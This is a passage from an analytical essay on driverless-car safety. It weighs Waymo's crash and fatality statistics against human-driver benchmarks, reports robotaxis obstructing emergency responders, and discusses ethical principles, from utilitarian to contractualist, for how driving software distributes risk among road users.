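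Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 3 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure is almost meaningless because it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles. San Francisco's comes from 25 crashes, and the exact Poisson method gives a range from 4 to 58 percent lower, so the improvement there could be small.

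Waymo's own estimate for San Francisco is much more favourable, at 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Its human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27, or about 1.9 after correcting for unreported crashes. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend heavily on the weighting. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 would still be about 64 percent below the corrected IIHS rate of 1.9.

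Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared types of crashes and found support for the idea that driverless cars crash differently from people. The comparison needs no mileage data, so it can cover every company. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the categories that NHTSA uses for a national sample of police-reported crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 19 and 56 percent of the human share, depending on the definitions. Crashes where one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share, although Jang could not fully check how well the model recognised them. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, while human drivers do both equally often.

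These are shares of crashes, so they can't show that driverless cars crash less. A fleet could have a low share of single-vehicle crashes just because it had many crashes of other kinds.

Jang also measured how much empty cars contribute to the lower injury figures. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66 percent of those involving human drivers. Among crashes of driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Having fewer people in danger is a benefit, but it doesn't mean the software drives well. Waymo's best reply is that airbags open in empty cars too, and crashes that set off an airbag are down by 82 percent.

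### What the record shows about deaths

At least three fatal crashes have involved a Waymo, and all three Waymos were empty. Besides the San Francisco and Dallas crashes, one happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. Boing Boing (2025) reported that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another car then struck him and drove off. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the Waymo had slowed down before the pedestrian hit it. A human driver or rider seems to have started all three crashes.

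Waymo publishes no separate rate for deaths because it thinks its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result, but we can make a rough comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were in two, not counting the Dallas crash, which happened later and in a city outside the comparison.

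The cars were in two fatal crashes, a third of the six expected for human drivers. But the confidence interval for two events runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the true rate could be anywhere from 96 percent lower than the human rate to about 20 percent higher. If the cars were as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, they would still have had two or fewer about 6 percent of the time.

The expected figure of six is also uncertain. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets are less likely to kill, so if Waymo does more of its driving there than human drivers do, human drivers on the same streets might have had fewer than six.

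Waymo's cars appear to have caused no deaths so far. When no events have been observed, statisticians can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is *r* per mile, the chance of no events in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. For Waymo, 3 divided by 271.3 million miles gives an upper limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

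The human figure of 2.2 includes every driver in a fatal crash, whether or not they were at fault, so comparing it with Waymo's upper bound doesn't show that Waymo has at least halved the risk. If, say, half of those drivers were at fault, human drivers would cause about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the same as Waymo's upper bound. A perfect record over this distance is therefore only just enough to suggest that the cars cause fewer deaths.

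The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes also cannot be applied to deaths. Of the 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers, only about six would have been fatal. A fleet that prevented all the nonfatal crashes but none of the fatal ones would still show a reduction of about 90 percent in serious crashes.

The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe both meet Waymo's definition of a serious crash. The company's city figures imply two serious crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, whose metropolitan area includes Tempe. If Waymo counted both fatal crashes, two of its three serious crashes killed someone.

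There are good reasons to expect fewer deaths. Waymo designs its cars to obey speed limits, and software doesn't get drunk or look at a phone. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But a company's simulation is much weaker evidence than miles driven on the road.

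Waymo's cars have probably been in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would have been, but the difference could still be due to chance. At the pace of spring 2026, the fleet would reach about 410 million miles in these areas in early 2027. If it had one more fatal crash by then, its total would be three, compared with nine expected for human drivers, and the top of the interval would fall just below the human rate.

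### Objections to the numbers

Waymo's staff chose the methods and helped write the studies, and the company has an obvious interest in the results. Waymo can answer this concern better than most companies could, because journals have reviewed the methods, the crash reports are public, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also found 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

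Outsiders still have to trust Waymo's mileage, but the company would have to claim more than five times the miles it had driven to make an average record look like an 82 percent reduction. A subtler problem is that companies write their own crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Jang's language model, using the company's accounts, classified only seven of them that way. The IIHS study used the same kind of account, so it isn't fully independent either.

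Some critics object that Waymo picks easy conditions. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) point out that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Comparing them with human drivers in the same areas answers much of this objection, because easy roads lower human crash rates too. However, Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because it lacks hourly data on human mileage. This may make its cars look less safe than they are, since crash rates are higher late at night and robotaxis may do more of their driving then than human drivers do.

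The objection is much stronger against applying the results elsewhere. None of the five areas gets much snow, so a regulator in Boston or Minneapolis can't assume that a percentage from Phoenix would hold there. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has begun to carry passengers.

Critics also object that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars affect safety on existing roads, where some drivers are drunk. That comparison seems right for a city considering total harm, although this depends on which drivers the robotaxis replace. A robotaxi that takes home someone who would have driven drunk prevents more harm than one that replaces a sober taxi driver.

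Comparing Waymo with better human drivers would narrow the gap, but probably not close it. In the Swiss Re study, Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. A careful driver would need a serious-crash rate of about a sixth of the average to match the upper end of Waymo's interval.

Waymo pools miles driven by many versions of its software, so a good record from 2023 may be a poor guide to the version on the road today. The company replies that most of the miles are recent and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. We can partly check whether older miles account for the good record by subtracting the March totals from the June ones. The newest 50 million miles had about 27 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 161. That is 83 percent lower, almost the same as the overall figure,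 so older miles don't seem to account for the result. The check is rough, because Waymo may revise earlier data between releases.

A future update could still be worse than any past one. The Poisson method assumes that crashes are independent, but a software fault can affect every car at once. In April 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A regulator can't use a confidence interval based on ordinary days to estimate how likely such a day is.

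Extra traffic is the objection that could most change the overall answer. In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, based on its estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes. The "at least" isn't justified, because 841 is a central estimate that could be too high. Waymo also assumed that every robotaxi mile replaced a mile of human driving. If someone takes a robotaxi instead of a bus, the car adds a small risk to the street and removes almost none.

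Waymo's cars have about 18 percent as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so they reduce injury crashes if every 100 of their miles replace more than about 18 miles of human driving, however much total traffic grows. Waymo therefore miscalculates when it says that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent before its cars increased the number of crashes.

Whether it passes that test depends on how riders would have travelled otherwise. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no rider aboard, so every 100 miles include about 52 with a passenger. If all of those passengers would have driven themselves, the cars replace 52 miles of human driving and cut injury crashes by about two-thirds. If only a third would have driven and the rest would have walked or taken the bus, the cars replace about 17 miles, and injury crashes rise slightly. The true number of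 miles replaced is probably higher than 17, because many riders would have taken a taxi, and taxis also drive around empty. The test is easier to pass for serious injuries, because the cars would need to replace just over 5 miles of human driving for every 100 they travel.

### How little we know about other companies

None of this evidence can be applied to Tesla, Zoox or any other operator. Operators have to report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this makes it impossible to know how often the others crash. The IIHS researchers also looked at Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its service. They found 41 crashes by its driverless cars that people might have reported to the police, but couldn't calculate a rate.

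Tesla reported two injury crashes from its Austin robotaxi service in July 2025 and none between August and mid-March 2026. It blacks out its crash descriptions, so outsiders can't judge even the reported crashes. The months without an injury crash mean little without knowing how many miles the cars drove. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about an even chance of driving 200,000 miles without an injury crash, but only a 4 percent chance of driving a million.

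Over the same months, Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility, which runs small services in several cities, reported two. These totals include crashes of cars with safety drivers aboard, so they don't measure driverless performance. One of those drivers had fallen asleep with a hand on the wheel. Apollo Go says it has driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove people's posts about crashes.

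American regulators could fix much of this with little effort. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring every operator to report its mileage by month and location, separating miles with a human supervisor from those without. A city or state with the power to set permit conditions could ask for the same figures before letting a company expand.

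## Finding out who gains and who loses

Driverless cars could cut a city's road deaths and still make its streets more dangerous for cyclists. In the imaginary city of a million people, human drivers kill 20 people a year, of whom 13 might be in cars, 5 on foot and 2 on bicycles. Driverless cars that replaced those drivers might kill 1 person in a car, 1 on foot and 3 on bicycles. Total deaths would fall from 20 to 5, but deaths among cyclists would rise by half, which the total alone would not show.

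To find out who gains and who loses, researchers can split the results by road user, type of crash, neighbourhood and time of day, and compare each part with what human drivers would have done. Each split leaves fewer crashes to count, so chance affects the results more.

### Waymo's results by road user

Waymo splits its injury crashes by type, using categories from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a paper by its own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The table covers the 220.6 million rider-only miles through March 2026. The expected figures are the human benchmark for the same distance. The last column is calculated from Waymo's count using the exact Poisson method, with the expected figure taken as known.

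| Injury crashes | Expected | Waymo | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% fewer | 84–97% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% fewer | 69–93% fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | 84% fewer | 66–94% fewer |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | 96% fewer | 93–98% fewer |
| Front-to-rear | 139 | 73 | 48% fewer | 34–59% fewer |

This is good evidence against the fear that Waymo protects its riders at the expense of people outside its cars. Even at the pessimistic end of each range, vulnerable road users had at least about two-thirds fewer injury crashes. The figures through June are similar, with 7 pedestrian crashes against 93 expected, 9 cyclist crashes against 65, and 8 motorcyclist crashes against 43. The recent evidence is weaker for motorcyclists, who had two injury crashes in the newest 50 million miles where about five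 were expected. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

Front-to-rear crashes fell by only about half, from an expected 139 to 73 for Waymo, but it matters which vehicle hit the other. Normally only one vehicle does the hitting, so the driver would have been hit from behind in about 70 of the expected crashes. Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as other vehicles hit them. If that ratio holds for Waymo's 73 crashes, Waymos ran into another vehicle about 8 times and were hit from behind about 65 times.

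The Waymo figure for rear-ending other vehicles, 8, is 89 percent below the human figure of 70. This fits the IIHS result, reported by Streetsblog (2026), that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. People in front of a Waymo have gained a great deal. Drivers behind one seem to run into it about as often as they would run into a human driver, since the figure for those crashes is 65, hardly below 70. The true figure could be anywhere from 28 percent lower to 19 percent higher, so these drivers may have gained or lost a little.

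Waymo's cars also show no clear improvement in two kinds of crash that set off an airbag. They had 8 head-on crashes where 11 were expected, though a car can do little about another vehicle coming straight at it. They also had 17 secondary crashes, in which an earlier collision spreads to the car, where 25 were expected.

### What the split leaves out

Waymo's figures don't show who got hurt, because they record only the worst injury anyone suffered in each crash. Waymo has a reasonable motive, since counting only its own riders' injuries would hide the harm to people outside the car. But a crash that gives the rider whiplash looks the same in the table as one that gives whiplash to the driver behind. A crash that injures one person also looks the same as one that injures four, because the federal reports give the worst injury and not the number of people injured.

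For the same reason, the six pedestrian crashes could have caused only bruises, or they could have left somebody permanently unable to walk. Waymo's total of three serious crashes is too small to split by road user. The figures also don't give the age, income or disability of the people injured, so a fall in pedestrian injuries overall could hide a rise among wheelchair users, for example.

Crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo are also missing, and this omission may hurt cyclists most. A cyclist who swerves around a robotaxi in a bike lane and falls under another car would not be counted among the nine.

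There are too few crashes to compare neighbourhoods, although anyone can download Waymo's mileage by area and a list of its crashes. If the 81 expected pedestrian crashes were spread evenly over 100 neighbourhoods, a neighbourhood where Waymos were exactly as dangerous to pedestrians as human drivers would still have a 44 percent chance of having none. Whole cities are large enough to compare. Through March, Waymo's injury crashes were 90 percent lower than the benchmark in San Francisco but 62 percent lower in Los Angeles.

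Working out who gains and who loses by time of day is harder still, because nobody has hourly mileage for human drivers. A nurse who walks home at 2 a.m. can't find out whether she has gained as much from driverless cars as somebody who walks at noon.

### Harms that crash counts miss

Human drivers sometimes block an ambulance, but they can usually see it, hear a police officer shouting and move. A robotaxi that stops in the wrong place may have nobody inside whom an officer could tell to move it. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who sat behind two stalled Waymos for 50 minutes and finally called the police.

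The evidence that this happens to emergency crews has grown during 2026:

- In March, according to city leaders in Austin, Waymos obstructed the response to a mass shooting.
- By June, Texas was bringing in rules that require companies to hold a licence and have an emergency response plan. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that they followed cases in which robotaxis had blocked first responders.
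- In July, NHTSA said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the companies, as Moon reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026).
- The same month, a San Francisco supervisor proposed fines after crews complained of blocked routes and slower responses, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).
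- In November, a Waymo tried to get past patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a California freeway while officers cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that the officers closed the gap and the car went back into line.

The Austin case comes from a CNN investigation that Maxwell summarised in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026). CNN's reporters reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos, and found hundreds of incidents. Besides the failures around school buses, Waymos had driven into construction zones and flooded streets, and had stopped across San Francisco during a power cut. One cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries that she says came from a collision with Waymos blocking a bike lane. Police officers checking on passengers who wouldn't get out have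 found them drunk and asleep. Waymo replied that these incidents are a tiny fraction of millions of rides, and that it has more than halved its emergency calls about passengers.

Waymo's reply is probably true, but it doesn't show how much harm the incidents do. CNN's hundreds of incidents don't show this either, because nobody has counted how often human drivers do the same things over the same distance, or measured how long the delays last. For a rough calculation, suppose that blocking an ambulance raises the patient's chance of dying by one percentage point. A hundred such delays would then cause one death on average. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, and Waymos were in two, so about 400 delays would cancel out that advantage. The real number of ambulance delays is very likely much lower, since most of CNN's incidents involved no ambulance.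 A city could collect this number, but as far as the public record shows, none does.

These harms also fall on different people. A patient waiting for an ambulance may be at home, a mile from the nearest robotaxi. She bears the risk without having agreed to it, just as a pedestrian does, but crash data broken down by type of road user would not include her.

### Who gets the ride and who gets the traffic

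A robotaxi service gives its customers rides and, if it is safer than human driving, makes streets safer for everyone near its cars, including people who never use it. A boy who walks to school along a street full of Waymos is probably safer because of them, even if his family could never afford a ride.

The safety benefits are not spread evenly, because Waymo drives where its customers want to go. A neighbourhood with many pedestrian deaths and few customers gets few of the safer cars, though it may get some empty ones if the company parks or charges its fleet there. A regulator could require service everywhere as a condition of the permit, but this would also bring more traffic to people who hadn't asked for it.

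In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, expects driverless cars to be a luxury at first. He worries that if manufacturers program them to put their occupants' safety above everyone else's, the rich will shift road risks onto people who can't afford to switch. He makes the same complaint about large SUVs, which protect the people inside but are more dangerous for everyone else.

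The worry applies more to cars that people own than to taxis, since someone who could never buy a driverless car may still be able to pay for a ride. Berkey grants that cheap rides would weaken his case. So far, the crash figures also count against the worst version of the worry, because people outside Waymos have gained a lot. His point still matters for privately owned driverless cars, whose buyers are likely to ask how well the car protects them.

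Companies have a commercial incentive to lean in that direction. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, quote a Mercedes-Benz manager who said that if you can be sure of saving only one person, you should "save the one in the car". They point out that a company has much better data on its passengers than on strangers, and that it is the passengers who pay.

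Borenstein and colleagues also describe a burden that non-users could bear even without a crash. Bicycles are hard for software to recognise, and one proposed remedy is for cyclists to carry a beacon that the cars can detect. This could help, and it might correct for cameras that detect some skin tones better than others. But cyclists would have to buy the device, keep it charged and let it reveal where they are. If designers came to rely on beacons, cyclists who left theirs at home would be in more danger than before. Borenstein and colleagues object that this moves responsibility for safety from the company to the people its cars endanger, much as the campaign against jaywalking did a century ago. They would also like cities to consider automated buses and trains, which carry people who can't afford taxis and put fewer vehicles on the street.

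### How driving software shares out risk

Every car on the road distributes risk all the time, mostly without anybody noticing:

- **Lane position.** A car that moves left to give a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic.
- **Speed.** A slower car does less damage to a pedestrian it hits, but drivers behind it may brake late or overtake badly.
- **Following distance.** A longer gap protects the people in front and the car's own rider, but other drivers may cut into it.

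Human drivers divide risk among road users by habit. Engineers have to write rules for doing so, or train a system that will end up doing it somehow. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, found a calculation for this in patents from Google and Waymo. For each possible action, the software multiplies the probability of each bad event by a penalty for how bad it would be, adds up the results and compares the totals. One patent describes moving away from a large truck even if that brings the car closer to a small one on the other side, and keeping further from vulnerable road users. The patents show what the companies have considered, but Waymo's cars don't necessarily drive this way today.

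Suppose a robotaxi is passing a cyclist while another car approaches. The penalty is 10 for hitting the cyclist and 4 for hitting the oncoming car.

| Position | Chance of hitting cyclist | Chance of hitting car | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of lane | 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 2 × 10 + 1 × 4 = 24 |
| Further left | 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 1 × 10 + 3 × 4 = 22 |

The software would move left, which halves the cyclist's risk and triples the risk to the people in the two cars. If the penalty for hitting the car were 6 instead of 4, the totals would be 26 and 28, and the software would stay in the centre. The penalties therefore determine who bears the risk, and Krügel and Uhl observe that the patents do not specify who sets them or how.

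### How people would share it

Krügel and Uhl put a version of this choice to 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant saw one picture of a driverless car between two other road users and could slide it left or right in 99 steps. The chance of a collision was lowest in the middle and rose increasingly fast towards either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved. The researchers varied how many people were in the cars on each side, whether one of the two road users was a cyclist, and whether the participant was riding in the driverless car.

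People moved the car slightly from the middle towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, by about two steps for each one-point rise in the ratio of passengers. If they had cared only about avoiding collisions, they would have left it in the middle. They did much the same when they imagined riding in the car, although leaving the middle made their own death more likely. In earlier experiments where deaths were certain, people had preferred to ride in cars that protected them whatever happened to others.

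When the researchers invited some participants back to check whether they had understood that the middle was safest for them, 99 of 108 gave the right answer. But the participants were risking only an imaginary life, and people who buy or hire real cars might choose differently. The sample is also less representative than it sounds, because the researchers kept only people who answered two comprehension questions correctly. This excluded more than half of the 4,104 people who began the survey, according to the preprint, Krügel and Uhl's *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022).

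The result for cyclists is less comforting. With one person on each side, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room than the car, though the difference could be due to chance. The more people they saw in the car, the closer they moved to the lone cyclist. Everyone died in every collision in the experiment, so cyclists' greater risk of being killed, the main reason to give them extra room, didn't apply. Real software following these preferences would also need a count of the people in each car.

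### What happens when the car takes on more risk

Engineers can test the sharing of risk in simulation. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a motion planner, the part of the software that works out a car's path over the next couple of seconds. They ran it through 683 scenes of junctions, merges and a highway. They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision and gave the planner three settings:

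- The egoistic setting minimised the risk to the driverless car.
- The altruistic setting minimised the risk to everyone else from that car.
- The collective setting minimised the average of the two.

Two road users in an encounter can face different risks. A collision between a car and a bicycle hurts the cyclist more than the people in the car, and a driver with a car in her blind spot can't predict what it will do. At a T-junction, the egoistic planner turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the other two planners stopped and let it pass.

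The collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent compared with the egoistic setting, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent on average. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer.

This suggests that a car can make other people noticeably safer while modestly raising the risk to its rider. The size of the benefit is hard to say. The percentages start from different baselines, so an 8 percent rise for the car could in principle be larger in absolute terms than a 20 percent fall for somebody else, although the total did not rise. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted. The researchers also chose by hand how uncertain the other road users were about the car. This uncertainty feeds into the risk score, so part of the improvement may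 come from the car being more predictable and not from fewer injuries. An average for other road users can also hide a higher risk for one of them.

### Rival principles for sharing risk

Suppose that 100,000 people in a city travel only by car and another 100,000 only by bicycle, and that a regulator can choose between three settings for driverless cars. The table shows deaths per year.

| | Car users | Cyclists | Total |
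|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Setting A | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Setting B | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Setting C | 9 | 9 | 18 |

**Least total risk** favours A. It is the simplest principle, and the collective planner follows something close to it. Berkey gives it priority over equality and argues that the two rarely conflict. Nobody knows beforehand which seat they will be in when something goes wrong, so minimising total harm tends to lower everyone's risk about equally. That reasoning holds for people who sometimes drive and sometimes ride in a taxi, but not for the cyclists in the table, who know they will be on a bicycle and would be six times as likely to die as the car users.

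**Equal treatment** seems to mean choosing C, where both groups face the same risk. But two more car users die under C than under B, and no cyclists are saved, which is hard to defend to the families of those two. Equal treatment could also mean equal gains, which would mean choosing A, where each group has eight fewer deaths than under human drivers. So a company that promises to treat all road users equally could mean either A or C.

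**Protecting the worst off** favors B, since cyclists are in the most danger and B does the most for them without the waste of C. B results in two more deaths than A. Applied strictly, the principle would justify any number of extra deaths among car users to save one more cyclist, as long as cyclists remained the group in more danger. Whether many smaller gains can together outweigh the claim of the worst off is a question about aggregation. The result also depends on how we define the groups, because the worst-off person might be a low-income driver in an old car.

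Antti Kauppinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, asks who created the risk. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, he imagines Jerry, whose well-maintained driverless car goes out of control through no fault of his. It can hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or go into a ravine with Jerry inside. Kauppinen argues that the car should by default put more of the risk on Jerry:

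1. Jerry chose to travel by car when he could reasonably have done otherwise, and he should have known that this might put somebody in danger.
2. Someone who makes such a choice is liable to some of the resulting harm. This means that he has partly lost his right not to suffer it, even though he isn't to blame.
3. Janey did nothing that makes her liable.
4. A third party who can direct the harm either way should direct it towards the person who is liable.
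5. The programmer is a third party.

Jerry's liability is low, so Kauppinen suggests the car could draw lots, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering Jerry and a one-in-five chance of endangering Janey.

According to Kauppinen, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue instead, in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, that Jerry did only what other users of driverless cars did and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen seems right to answer that bad luck frees Jerry from blame but doesn't make it fair for Janey to bear the harm from his outing. Another objection is that morality can't require people to die for strangers. That may excuse a driver who can't bring herself to steer into the ravine, but the programmer isn't in the car, and Jerry accepts only a tiny chance of death when he gets in.

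Kauppinen writes about unavoidable crashes, but his reason applies equally to lane position and speed, and it would favour B over A. Berkey similarly says that people in vehicles should bear more of the risk than pedestrians and cyclists, who endanger others much less.

The argument is weaker when the choice is between people in a robotaxi and people in a human-driven car, because both groups have chosen to travel by car. If the robotaxi is safer, its rider has also reduced the other driver's risk. Berkey thinks this would entitle riders to some priority if everyone could afford to switch, but doesn't while many can't. The argument is also weaker for a disabled rider with no other way to get to hospital, since Kauppinen's first step requires a reasonable alternative. The company created the risk for profit, but it can't be physically injured in a crash.

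Kauppinen's view has a more troubling consequence for pedestrians. If three men race drunkenly into the road, he thinks a driver should not swerve into a bystander to save them, because they created the danger. If three marathon runners enter the road because of a bad sign, he thinks they are as innocent as the bystander, so the driver should swerve to save the greater number. People can often tell such cases apart, but software mostly can't. Kauppinen concludes that automation would save lives but "not necessarily save the right lives", and that this counts somewhat against driverless cars in crowded places. He allows that the lives saved may be worth it if such cases are rare. They surely are rare, and a human driver with half a second to react doesn't judge them well either. Software that guesses which pedestrians are at fault would probably be worse, since pedestrians fared badly when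 cities began sorting them into careful walkers and jaywalkers.

A regulator could aim for the least total harm, refuse any setting that puts pedestrians or cyclists in more danger than human drivers do, and, when the totals are close, choose the setting that better protects people outside the car. Under this rule, B is a reasonable choice, though someone who gives more weight to the two extra deaths could fairly prefer A. To apply this rule, the regulator would have to ask companies what penalties their software uses, or test how much room the cars leave.

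An empty robotaxi is a much easier case. It has no rider to protect, so all of these principles allow it to drive into a wall to avoid a cyclist, as long as the swerve endangers nobody else. In California, such a rule would apply to nearly half of the miles Waymo drives.

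## Weighing many small gains against a few deaths

Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, and that driverless cars in their place would kill 20, including five whom human drivers would have killed anyway. Each year the cars would save 95 people and kill 15 who would otherwise have lived, and a regulator who allows the cars owes the families of those 15 a reason.

If we assume for now that the danger falls evenly on everyone, each resident's yearly risk of dying on the road drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. We can describe this benefit as 95 lives saved or as a million small gains in safety, and several of the disagreements below come from preferring one description to the other.

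### Adding up gains and losses

A utilitarian chooses the option with the greatest expected total well-being. If the people involved are of similar ages and health, a utilitarian would clearly choose the cars, because 80 fewer people die. But the answer could change, because a utilitarian counts well-being rather than deaths as such. If the 95 people saved had an average of eight years left to live and the 15 people killed had an average of seventy, the cars would save 760 years of life and take 1,050.

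Critics object that adding up gains and losses across people, which philosophers call aggregation, ignores the separateness of persons. According to this objection, as Steuwer explains in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021), a utilitarian treats everybody's benefits and burdens as if they belonged to a single being. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person gets both. But if someone else gets the health, the person who suffers the pain is not compensated for it. C. S. Lewis similarly pointed out that when two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody there feels twice the pain.

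The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. With enough viewers, their annoyance adds up to more than his pain, but leaving him there seems clearly wrong.

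Suppose driverless cars killed 15 people a year and saved nobody, but gave 600,000 riders ten extra free minutes a day. The riders would gain 36.5 million hours a year. If each victim would have lived another 40 years, the 15 together would lose about 3.5 million waking hours. A utilitarian who valued all these hours equally would have to approve of the cars.

Regulators often use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up gains and losses. *So severe and close restraint*, an article on public health emergencies, reports critics' argument that the method permits sacrificing some people's interests for the greater benefit of others, and so fails to justify a policy to everyone it affects.

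The objection is much weaker against the original example, where the cars save lives. Each of the 95 would lose as much by dying as each of the 15 does, so nobody is weighing a death against a missed football match. The objection does give a regulator a reason not to count riders' convenience against deaths.

### Judging by each person's prospects

Under Scanlon's alternative, contractualism, a policy is permissible if it rests on principles that no affected person could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains the two rules that distinguish this view from utilitarianism. First, people may object only for personal reasons, so they can't add their complaints to anyone else's. Second, nobody can reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. If killing one man would spare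 ten million people slight discomfort, we would have to let him live, because his complaint would outweigh each of theirs individually.

This works well when we know who will suffer what. When we know only the risks, contractualists disagree about when to assess people's complaints. Ex ante contractualists compare everyone's prospects before anything has happened, and treat a 1 in 50,000 chance of death as a very small burden, while ex post contractualists compare what eventually happens to each person.

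James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, recommends the ex ante version. He accepts that it brings contractualism close to cost-benefit analysis, but thinks we can separate "good aggregation", which public policy can't do without, from the bad kind. He also points out that a regulator has to consider risks that an individual may ignore. The chance of killing somebody on one trip to the shop may be too small for a driver to think about, but a regulator may have to change the rules because that risk is repeated over thousands of trips.

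Johann Frick argued for the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) with a case about a virus that will kill a million children unless they all get the same vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of staying completely healthy but would otherwise fail, so about 1,000 children would die.

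Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, works through the argument for one child, Ann. In the example, a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The safe vaccine gives her 8, while the risky one gives her an expected 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, so someone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky one. The same is true of every other child, so the risky vaccine is best for each of them beforehand. Frick describes this as counting the numbers without aggregating, since it doesn't involve adding one child's interests to another's.

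The city's decision has the same structure. Someone who cared about only one resident, and knew nothing special about her, would choose the cars because they cut her risk by four-fifths. Beforehand, no resident has a complaint against allowing the cars, but each has a small one against refusing them, because refusal would leave each resident with an extra 1 in 12,500 chance of dying each year. The mayor could tell the mother of one of the 15 that when the city decided, the cars were the safer choice for her son too. This probably wouldn't comfort her much, but it is a reason that concerns her son, whereas a utilitarian could point only to the other people the cars save.

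### Frick's decomposition test

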